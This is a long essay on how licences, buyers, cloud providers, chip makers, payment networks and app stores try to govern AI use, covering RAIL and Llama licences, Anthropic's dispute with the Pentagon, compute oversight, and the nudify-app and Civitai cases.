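Anthropic could find those attackers because they sent their requests to its computers. A developer that publishes a model's weights doesn't receive users' requests, so it relies on a licence. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) advocated using licences to make responsible use legally enforceable, as a complement to legislation. The resulting licences, known as Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), let people copy and adapt a model but forbid certain uses.

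The clauses are broad. One licence from BigScience, an international research project, forbids using its model "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others", which could cover satire as well as stalking. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) compared 77 clauses from seven licences and found that almost all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law.

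Meta's licence for its Llama models incorporates an acceptable use policy. It also requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to negotiate a separate licence, a condition aimed at Meta's largest rivals. By contrast, the MIT licence, which programmers have used for decades, places no limits on use.

| Terms | Limits on use | What users must pass on | What the developer can do about a breach |
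|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Usage policy, listed countries, sometimes ownership | Responsibility for their own users' conduct | Close the account |
| BigScience's RAIL licence | A list of forbidden uses | The same limits, for the model and versions derived from it | Go to court |
| Llama licence | Acceptable use policy | A copy of the licence | End the licence and demand deletion |
| MIT licence | None | The copyright notice and licence text | Nothing, because no use is forbidden |

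A developer can demand that a user delete downloaded weights, but it cannot check that the user complied. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) points out that automated scanners can find a licensed model inside a program but may not detect whether anyone is using it for a forbidden purpose. The paper suggests marking models or their outputs so that investigators can trace them. These marks would help identify the model behind a fake news article, but not one that a criminal runs privately if its output never becomes public.

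The legal basis is also uncertain. Copyright binds everyone, including people who never agreed to a licence, but courts have not settled whether it protects model weights, which a computer produces during training. If it does not, the licence is only a contract. Someone who gets the file from a friend or a file-sharing site may have agreed to nothing, in which case privity would bar the developer's claim.

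Llama's history shows how little a ban on military use can achieve. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early Llama model for military use, which Meta's policy forbade. Meta called the use unauthorised, but it could not take the model back. A few days later it announced that it would let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama, so the ban also depended on Meta's willingness to keep it.

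### How often the clauses survive

Only a minority of AI model licences restrict how the model may be used. McDuff and colleagues examined 1.7 million models on the hosting site Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. They report that licences with use restrictions covered 12.1 per cent and open-source licences 61.5 per cent, which is consistent only if these are shares of the licensed models. They describe adoption of use restrictions as growing, but also cite earlier work in which the share had passed 20 per cent by about the end of 2023, so the number of restricted models may have grown while their share fell. Well-known model families without such restrictions include Alibaba's Qwen, Microsoft's Phi and models from the French company Mistral.

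Many licence restrictions disappear when someone builds on a model. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified about 136,000 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that run roughly 7,000 popular models from Hugging Face. In 35.5 per cent of the steps from a model to a program, a permissive licence replaced restrictive terms. Where a model's licence limited its use, only 0.4 per cent of the steps kept a licence of that kind.

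That last figure probably exaggerates the lawbreaking. A program may download the model from Hugging Face each time it runs, and the program's MIT licence may be meant to cover only the programmer's own code. But Jewitt and colleagues note that licences with use limits commonly require programs to include the original terms, whatever licence applies to the rest of the code. At least, people who use one of these programs will rarely learn from its licence files that some uses are forbidden. Much of this looks like carelessness, since the researchers' software could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4 per cent of the conflicts it found in programs.

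Adapted models show the same drift. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced licences from original models to versions that others trained from them. When the licence changed, it usually went from a restrictive one, such as those for Llama and Google's Gemma, to a more permissive one. The study's explanation is that pressure for openness outweighs the fear of a lawsuit. Developers could change that by suing, but a lawsuit over one hobbyist's model would cost far more than it could recover. Hosts can act more cheaply by removing models. Hugging Face, for example, has removed one and cited a clause of the model's licence, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023).

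### The contract that made garment factories safer

Clothing brands had a similar problem with their supplier codes. A typical code forbids locked fire exits and gives the brand a right to inspect, but the brand decides whether to use that right. Workers at factories supplying Walmart sued the company, arguing that its code entitled them to protection. A US federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2009. The judges held that Walmart had reserved a right to inspect its suppliers but had not promised anyone to use it, and that the workers could not enforce the code as third-party beneficiaries.

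On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors had visited factories in the building for Western buyers but had not examined its structure. Within weeks, brands and unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which more than 200 brands eventually joined.

The Accord differed from a supplier code mainly in who held the rights. Two global union federations and several Bangladeshi unions signed it alongside the brands, so representatives of the workers at risk could enforce it. Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on the steering committee, and the International Labour Organization provided a neutral chair. If the committee could not resolve a complaint against a brand, the unions could take it to arbitration, and national courts could enforce the decision.

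Each brand had to require its suppliers to accept inspections by independent engineers, who published their findings. The brand also had to make sure the factory could afford the repairs, through loans, higher prices or other means. If a factory refused to cooperate, every signatory had to stop buying from it, so its owner could not escape by switching to another signatory, as a polluter in Gujarat could by switching to a more lenient auditor. The brands paid for the inspections according to how much they bought, up to $500,000 a year each.

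Engineers inspected more than 1,600 factories. By the end of the first five-year term, in 2018, factories had fixed more than four-fifths of the hazards found in the initial inspections, and by 2020 more than nine-tenths. They installed fire doors and alarms, strengthened columns and removed locks from exits. Most factories missed their original deadlines, and some of the most expensive repairs took years.

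In 2016 the unions also used their right to arbitration against two brands, accusing them of failing to make suppliers repair their factories on time and of not helping to pay for the repairs. Both brands settled after the tribunal agreed to hear the claims. One paid $2.3 million, of which $2 million went towards repairs at more than 150 factories.

The repairs are good evidence that the contract changed what factories did, because engineers went back to check them. The number of lives it saved is harder to estimate, because the Accord had no control group and the government and a rival scheme run by North American brands were inspecting factories at the same time. The best causal evidence comes from that rival scheme. The economist Laura Boudreau worked with its 29 buyers to enforce a Bangladeshi law on worker safety committees at a random half of 84 factories. Compliance with the law rose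 and measured safety improved slightly, without lowering wages or productivity, but badly managed factories did not improve.

A version for AI would need the largest buyers of frontier models to sign the same contract, pay for inspections and agree to drop any developer that refused to fix the problems inspectors found. Finding an equivalent of the unions would be harder. Garment workers are an identifiable group whose unions can sign a contract and bring a claim, whereas an AI-assisted cyberattack might harm almost anyone, and no organisation represents everyone at risk. A hospital association or a consumer group could take the role for some risks if buyers were willing to give it enforceable rights, which clothing brands gave the unions only after more than a thousand deaths had put the brands' names in the news.

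### When the customer is the Pentagon

All these contracts depend on the customer either accepting the supplier's terms or going elsewhere. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, rejected Anthropic's terms and punished the company for insisting on them.

The government had gained access to Claude through a chain of contracts. *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* traces Claude's use by intelligence and defence agencies to a November 2024 partnership with Palantir, a data company. Later, the department used special government versions of Claude through partner platforms, which agreed to a looser usage policy than the one for ordinary customers. This policy allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District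 of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it technically and could not directly see how the department used the model. The developer at the top of the supply chain in the phishing example would be in much the same position.

In autumn 2025 the department demanded a new clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind. The department held that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military decisions. That objection has merit, because elected governments answer to voters and courts, while Anthropic's executives do not. But if the law does not address what AI can now do, a promise to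 use the model lawfully adds little protection.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger national security. He also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act instead and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. The government was using the supply chain to enforce its own terms, by making contractors choose between working with the Pentagon and working with Anthropic.

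Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed. In California, a federal judge ruled on 27 August that the measures were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. The department had argued that Anthropic might tamper with Claude through a back door. The judge found that no such access existed and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than other AI models.

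The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled the other way on 25 September, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The decision lets the Pentagon continue to exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree to the rehearing, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

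The department cancelled the contracts in the spring, including an agreement worth up to $200 million, and they are gone whatever the court decides. In March it ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to the court's opinion as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The removal took longer. A senior official said in Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers by 10 September. In October Palantir's technology chief said that Claude had "already been replaced", with no effect on operations, as Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*. Palantir sells to the Pentagon and has reason to describe the change as painless, but the Pentagon clearly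 had alternatives, including models from OpenAI and xAI.

A final victory for Anthropic could remove the supply chain label, but it would not restore the two bans, because even the California judge accepted that the department may choose its suppliers. In January Hegseth had ordered the department to include the "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The Pentagon is using its buying power to make AI suppliers drop their own rules, whereas Home Depot used its buying power to make timber suppliers accept stricter ones. A developer can keep such a ban in its contracts if it is willing to lose the customer, but the ban restrains the customer only if rival suppliers insist on it too.

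## What can cloud providers and chip makers enforce?

A customer who rejects one developer's terms can rent another developer's model, but developers have fewer alternatives when they need computing power, or compute. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, called AI accelerators, linked together in a data centre. Few companies design these chips, and few own enough to rent them out on that scale.

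### Why compute is a chokepoint

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI because of its physical properties and its small number of suppliers. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm in secret, but a building full of chips is harder to hide. Its owner can also deny people access, and an inspector can count the chips.

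Nvidia has about 90 per cent of the market for AI accelerators, according to Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), a Chinese business article. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips supply a little over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with Google's and Amazon's chips supplying much of the rest. The two figures are probably compatible, because Google and Amazon use many of their chips themselves, and those chips add to capacity without being counted as sales.

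Amazon had 26 per cent of the cloud market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19 per cent and Google 16 per cent (Haranas, *Cloud Market Share Q3*, 2026). Those shares include ordinary services such as website hosting. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI chip capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic depended almost entirely on these companies for their compute, according to Epoch AI's newsletter.

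Developers are trying to become less dependent on Nvidia. Google and Amazon now sell their own chips to outsiders, and Huxiu reports that OpenAI is developing one with the chip company Broadcom. Chinese chips made up more than half of China's AI chip market by July 2026, although Nvidia still dominated frontier training (Li, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, 2026). Nvidia would still hurt almost any developer by refusing to supply it, but each new supplier makes such a refusal less damaging.

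### Four jobs for a cloud provider

Banks check who their customers are, keep records of payments and freeze suspicious accounts. Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers do similar work for AI regulators, divided into four roles.

| Role | What the provider would do | Feasibility in 2024 | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing | Protect models and data from theft and sabotage | Good enough against opportunistic attackers, but not state-backed hackers | Large providers already offer this because customers want it |
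| Record-keeping | Record who used how much compute | High | Providers already do this for billing; the EU also requires large data centres to report their energy use |
| Verifying | Check customers' identities and the type and size of their computing jobs | Likely for identity, type and size; impossible for code and data without looking inside the job | Providers collect names and payment details; a US plan for stricter checks stalled |
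| Enforcing | Suspend customers who break the rules | High for a whole account; impossible for one model within an account without seeing the customer's code or data | Providers close accounts under their own terms of service |

Providers had commercial reasons to keep records and protect their data centres before anyone proposed these roles. The proposal would have added a duty to use those records to look for dangerous AI development. The United States came close to imposing part of that duty.

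In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and to report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Private companies would have done the checking, but public law would have required it. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, a law firm's summary, lists audits, government approval of each company's identification programme, and civil and criminal penalties among the proposal's provisions.

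The proposed rule relied on two presidential orders. President Trump signed the first in 2021, and it calls for the identity checks. President Biden signed the second, on AI, in 2023, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. The identity checks therefore kept their legal basis, but the rule was still a proposal when AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, collected its text in March 2025. The rule would not have covered American customers, though Heim and colleagues recommend extending the checks to those who use frontier-scale compute.

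### What a provider can work out from a bill

Suppose a developer rents 20,000 accelerators for 90 days. At full speed, each performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, an operation being a single addition or multiplication. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so the provider assumes that they achieve 40 per cent of full speed. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, which gives:

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ operations

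California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. On this estimate, the run is well below that threshold.

The bill shows the type and number of chips and the length of the rental, but the figure of 40 per cent of full speed is a guess. At full speed, the same rental would provide about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, so a provider cannot rule out a run above the threshold from the bill alone. The developer would cross the threshold by keeping the chips at 64 per cent of full speed, which would be unusually efficient. It could also cross it by using less precise numbers, since many accelerators work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Providers can narrow the range with the measurements of power use and network traffic that they already collect to maintain their equipment.

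Those measurements also help show what kind of job the customer is running. Heim and colleagues expect frontier training to keep the chips steadily busy, produce regular patterns of traffic between them and send little data to the internet. In one experiment they cite, software identified AI jobs across ten types of model with 95 per cent accuracy. The conditions were fairly standardised, though, and even a 5 per cent error rate could be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. A customer willing to lose some speed can also disguise a job.

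The purpose of the run is much harder to infer. A model for designing medicines and a model for breaking into computers could use the same number of chips for the same 90 days. The bill also doesn't show which data the developer used or whether it tested the model for dangerous abilities. To check these things, the provider would need to see the customer's code and data, which cloud services are built to keep private. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", which runs jobs in a protected part of the hardware, could eventually let a customer prove a specific fact about a job without revealing everything else.

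A developer can also divide its work between providers. If it rents a cluster of the same size from each of two providers for 90 days, each will estimate 6 × 10²⁵ operations, but the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶. A single training run is hard to split this way because it usually needs its chips close together. But SB 53 also counts later stages, such as fine-tuning, and the developer can move the model to another provider for those. Neither provider would notice unless they compared records.

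A cluster of this size doesn't stand out much either. The world's AI chips are equivalent to around 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). An H100 is roughly as fast as the chips in this example, so the developer would rent about a thousandth of the world's capacity.

### When Microsoft cut off a military unit

Microsoft used its terms of service against a powerful customer in 2025. On 6 August, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft (2025) responded that its standard terms prohibit storing data obtained through mass surveillance of civilians, and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.

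On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions, including ones for cloud storage and AI services, JNS reports. The ministry kept other subscriptions. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* describes this as the first known case of an American technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military since the war in Gaza began.

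Journalists discovered the surveillance, and Microsoft employees had been protesting against the company's military contracts. Microsoft's own checks had not been enough. In May, after an earlier review, it had reported no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Smith explained in September that the new review did not look at the customer's files. It found support for parts of the Guardian's report in Microsoft's business records, including records of how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands. Billing data was useful once investigators knew what to look for. Without the report, a bill for storing thousands of terabytes of phone calls would have looked much like a bill for storing satellite images.

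Unit 8200 may have moved most of the data before Microsoft acted. The Guardian's sources said that the unit moved it out of the Netherlands within days of the first report and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's questions, so the destination is unconfirmed. If the sources are right, Microsoft ended its own involvement but did not stop the surveillance.

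A frontier developer would find it harder to switch providers, because many companies can store phone calls but few have tens of thousands of accelerators to spare at short notice. A cloud provider could at least delay the developer by refusing service, and rivals could make the delay much longer if they refused too.

### What a chip maker controls after a sale

A cloud provider keeps the hardware and can cut off a customer's access at any time. Once Nvidia sells a chip, though, the buyer can use it without further permission. Nvidia still has a few private ways to influence what happens to the chip, but each has a serious weakness.

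Nvidia's sale terms can forbid the buyer to resell chips to certain customers, but because of privity, this promise does not bind later owners. Nvidia could not use its US patents against later owners either, because the US Supreme Court held in *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017) that a company gives up its patent rights in a product when it sells it, whatever restrictions the contract contains.

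Chips also need software, which Nvidia licenses instead of selling. Since 2017, the licence for its gaming chips' software has barred most use in data centres, which protects Nvidia's sales of more expensive chips. Nvidia could also add a safety condition to its licences, but a smuggler would have little reason to obey it, and software already downloaded usually keeps working.

A location check could detect some smuggled chips. Nvidia's computers would send a message to a chip, which would sign its reply with a secret key, and the delay would limit how far away the chip could be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because the network may just be busy. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had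 built location software that customers could choose to install, but smugglers presumably won't install it.

Export controls are public law. The American government decides which chips companies may send to which countries, and it can prosecute resellers who never signed a contract with Nvidia. It can also abandon controls it has proposed, as the Commerce Department did in March 2026 when it withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Nvidia is obeying the law when it turns down a buyer because of these controls. It would be acting as a private regulator if it refused a legal sale, for instance to a developer that had not tested its models.

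Even criminal law has not kept advanced AI chips out of China. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as Huang's first acknowledgement that Nvidia's advanced AI chips had reached China through smuggling. Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports that Huang maintained the company had complied with export controls, and The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports that he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain.

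Nvidia could have obeyed the law even if smugglers obtained its chips. For example, Nvidia might sell chips to a server maker, which builds them into computers and sells those to a distributor, which supplies a data centre company in Southeast Asia. If that last company secretly ships some of the computers to China, Nvidia's own sale may still have been legal. The senators are still investigating whether Nvidia ignored warning signs.

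Some Chinese developers may not need to smuggle chips. According to Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that they were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A location check would not reveal this use, because the chips would be where their owner had said they were. Customer identification still matters because the owner knows, or could find out, who is renting the chips. The American proposal of 2024 would have covered foreign companies that resold American cloud services, but probably not a Singaporean company that rented out chips it had bought itself.

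### Suppliers that own part of the developer

Many of the companies that could cut off a frontier developer's computing power also profit from its growth. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. Amazon and Google have also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and rent chips to it. Microsoft has owned roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI since OpenAI restructured in October 2025.

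If Microsoft suspended OpenAI over a safety problem, it would lose rent and reduce the value of its own shares, whereas much of the possible harm from ignoring the problem would fall on people outside either company. Cutting off a small customer that sends phishing emails costs far less, so Microsoft's willingness to enforce its terms against such customers is weak evidence of how it would treat OpenAI.

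A second problem is that Google has invested in Anthropic but also competes with it through Gemini. Google might check Anthropic too loosely in order to protect its investment, or too strictly in order to help Gemini. Closer checks would also give Google more information about Anthropic's training runs, so Anthropic would have good reason to resist the checks even if it had nothing dangerous to hide.

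Heim and colleagues want the same rules to apply when a company uses its own data centres, so that Google could not avoid scrutiny by claiming it has no customer. But somebody outside Google would have to check its records. Banks have a similar conflict of interest over profitable customers, which is one reason governments inspect the banks too.

Developers are also starting to provide compute themselves. The analyst John Dinsdale told Haranas that Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI, are among the world's 20 largest cloud providers. If they move more of their training into their own data centres, outside cloud providers will be able to see or switch off less of it.

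## How do payment networks, app stores and hosts regulate AI services?

A developer with its own data centres still depends on other companies to reach the public. It probably needs card payments and a place in the app stores to sell subscriptions, and it needs a website to host any model it gives away. The companies that provide these services set rules for their customers. They have enforced these rules in AI mainly against tools that make fake sexual images of real people, most of whom have never used the tools.

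### How a card network's rules reach a website

Suppose a website charges $10 a month for an image generator. When someone subscribes with a Mastercard, Mastercard's network carries the payment from the subscriber's bank to the website's bank, called the acquirer. The website usually signs up through a payment processor, such as Stripe, which works with an acquirer. Mastercard binds the acquirer by contract, the acquirer binds the processor, and the processor binds the website.

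Mastercard's rules for adult websites, in force since October 2021, show how much a network can demand this way. According to *MasterCard Inc. Complaint* (2023), in which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asks the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the company, the acquirer must register each site with Mastercard and certify that the site can take down prohibited content. The site must let Mastercard log in on request and send it a monthly report of flagged content.

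Unlike the start-up in the phishing example, which had little reason to act against a paying subscriber, an acquirer has a strong reason to act because the network can fine it for a website's violations. If an acquirer earns $20,000 a year from the image site and would pay a $200,000 fine if Mastercard found banned content there, it can expect to lose money on the site once the yearly chance of a fine exceeds 10 per cent, even though the site will most likely do nothing wrong.

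The acquirer's contract normally allows it to end the service without proving a violation in court. The website could sue, but it might run out of money before a judge heard the case. It may also struggle to find another acquirer, because Mastercard keeps a database of merchants that acquirers have dropped for serious violations, and acquirers check it before they accept a new customer.

### How Civitai lost its card payments

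Civitai is a website where people share image-generation models and buy credits to run them. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified almost 35,000 downloadable models for imitating particular people, most of them on Civitai. Many were small add-ons that enable a general image model to reproduce one person's face. Users had downloaded the models nearly 15 million times, and 96 per cent of the models the researchers analysed targeted women.

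According to Civitai's later account, payment processors told the AI site in January 2025 to remove all sexual content or lose their services. *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, from 404 Media, reports that the site tried narrower restrictions in April. It banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes, stopped people from earning money with images of real people and made those images harder to find.

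Civitai lost its card processor despite its new rules. On 20 May, it told users that processors had decided the site was "still outside their comfort zone" (*Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025*, 2025). Civitai kept the rules because specialist processors would not talk to it without them. Its old processor then cut it off a day earlier than announced.

On 22 May, Civitai banned all models and images of real people, including harmless ones such as fan art of Harrison Ford as Indiana Jones. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) calls this a requirement for continuing talks with payment companies. It also cites the Take It Down Act, a new American law against publishing intimate images without consent, so payment pressure was probably not the only cause.

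Civitai turned to gift cards and cryptocurrency for payment. The number of users buying credits fell from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. In October, Civitai (2025) launched a separate site without sexual content, which accepts cards through Stripe, and kept sexual content on the original site. The processors were no longer tied to that content, but it remained online. The ban on depicting real people did more for people who don't use the site, although the processors' original demand concerned sexual content in general.

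Tensor.Art, a similar site, came under the same pressure in mid-2025. It "temporarily" restricted pornographic content and models of celebrities, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

### Where the removed models went

Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their models before it deleted them. Users organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hugging Face also prohibits sexual content made without consent, but *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) notes that some models that broke its rules remained available even after others were removed.

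Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, traced image models across eight hosting sites. They collected 23,947 models advertised for purposes that at least one major host prohibits or restricts, and found that about 12 per cent were still accessible after their original host had banned them. CivArchive, a site that publishes no content rules, helps people find them by listing models from other hosts and linking to copies of the files, many of which are on Hugging Face.

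Nearly four-fifths of the collected models that CivArchive added in April 2025 came from Civitai on 24 April, the day after Civitai's first policy change. Wang and colleagues call this a migration, but CivArchive copies listings from other sites, so the models may have been imported in bulk rather than moved by their developers. The researchers also report that new uploads of such models to Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. This is weak evidence about the effect of the ban on models of real people, because the whole collection contained only 935 of them. Most of the others made sexual images, which Civitai still allowed, or copied protected characters.

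Hugging Face could probably disrupt this archive more than Civitai can. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 archived files to Hugging Face, where just 424 accounts had uploaded them. But about 80 per cent of the folders containing these files had no description or an empty one, so a moderator searching descriptions for forbidden words would miss those folders. Hugging Face did not answer WIRED's questions about its moderation, though some pages promoting fake-nude services disappeared after the magazine contacted it.

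Hosts cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded, but they can still make models harder for newcomers to find.

### Did cutting off services reduce the abuse?

MrDeepfakes, a large website for fake pornography, closed on 5 May 2025 after a "critical service provider" withdrew permanently. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined what happened afterwards on three other websites.

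The researchers estimated how active each site's section for fake or AI-generated sexual images would have been without the two events. They based this forecast on other pornographic sections of the same site, weighted so that their combined activity matched that section's activity before the events. The deepfake section of one unnamed forum received 737 more posts a week than forecast, and a board for requests on 4chan, an anonymous forum, received 3,294 more. In a sample of 1,000 threads from the 4chan board, 86 per cent began with a request for fake sexual images, often of girlfriends, classmates or colleagues.

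Former MrDeepfakes users probably do not account for all of the increase. MrDeepfakes recorded 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week, so the increase on the unnamed forum alone was more than five times MrDeepfakes' average traffic. Image generators were also improving, which would have raised activity in these sections more than in the ordinary pornography sections used for the forecast. On the unnamed forum, the increase began before both the closure and the new law. The study is therefore good evidence that they did not suppress this activity elsewhere, but weaker evidence that they caused it to grow.

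Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also review research on payment bans, which finds that websites usually adapt by finding other sources of income. Civitai did so but lost more than half its buyers. Nobody knows how many fewer fake images people made as a result, because anyone with a downloaded model can run it on a private computer.

These results mostly concern people committed enough to join a forum or install a model. Removing an easy tool could still stop a pupil who wants a quick fake of a classmate, and that pupil might look in an app store.

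### What app review misses

Apple and Google check apps before listing them, can reject updates and can remove an app at any time. Both prohibit "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photo of someone into a fake nude. But the same technique has harmless uses, such as putting a friend's face on a film poster, so an app's name and description may not reveal that it can make fake nudes.

In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) searched Apple's and Google's app stores for "face swap" and found 420 apps. They tested the 155 that worked and let users combine two photos of their choice. In each app they tried to put a clothed person's face on a nude body, using four pairs of AI-generated images that varied in sex and skin tone. About 70 per cent of the tested apps had no technical safeguard against this (80 per cent of those from Apple's store and 59 per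 cent of those from Google's). None was presented as a nudify app. A store reviewer could have found most of these failures by uploading the same four pairs.

The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, created two Apple and two Google accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy and switched on parental controls for one account of each type. It searched the app stores for 14 terms, such as "face swap" and "AI photo editor", and tested the first 15 apps that each search returned. Its report, *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026), says the accounts could access 135 apps capable of making sexual fakes. The stores had blocked some obvious search terms, including "nudify", but relied on developers' own descriptions to set age ratings.

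Those 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. Both totals cover all uses of the apps, and many people presumably used them only for ordinary photo editing. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, wrongly treats the $3.9 billion as Apple's and Google's revenue. The stores receive only a commission on sales, but this still gives them a financial interest in popular apps.

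Better testing before approval would not catch every app, because developers can change an app after it passes. In November 2026, WIRED reported on a network of more than 400 apps and websites that the research group AI Forensics had uncovered. Users who installed one app from the store saw features for hairstyles and outfits, while users who arrived through certain adverts on Meta's platforms could see a page for making sexual images. The app loaded its content from the developer's server, so the developer could show the store's reviewers something harmless.

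*日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026) reports that researchers found 444 app records, but only 27 of those apps were still on Google Play and 21 in Apple's store on 11 September. Apple told WIRED that "these apps complied with our rules when we reviewed them" (Gangwar, 2026, *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*). It removed 19 apps after the magazine supplied the web addresses involved. Google had removed most of the apps before WIRED contacted it.

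Outsiders had prompted several earlier removals too. Apple removed 15 apps and Google seven after a Tech Transparency Project report in April, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. In July, San Francisco's city attorney sent both companies legal letters about 13 apps, accusing the companies of aiding illegal pornography and threatening penalties of at least $25,000 per violation. Google removed all five of the apps listed from its store. Apple removed three of the eight from its own and told four other developers to fix theirs or face removal, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting from AI nudify* (2026).

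Google says it has suspended hundreds of nudify apps, so the stores sometimes act even when no one has embarrassed them. But three months after San Francisco's letters, dozens of these apps were still available to the 13-year-old's accounts in each store. Some apps that the stores had removed kept working on the test phones.

### When the offender was Grok

In January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexual images of real women and children. Many shared them on Musk's social network, X. Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove both apps until Musk dealt with the problem (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Markey and Luján Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*).

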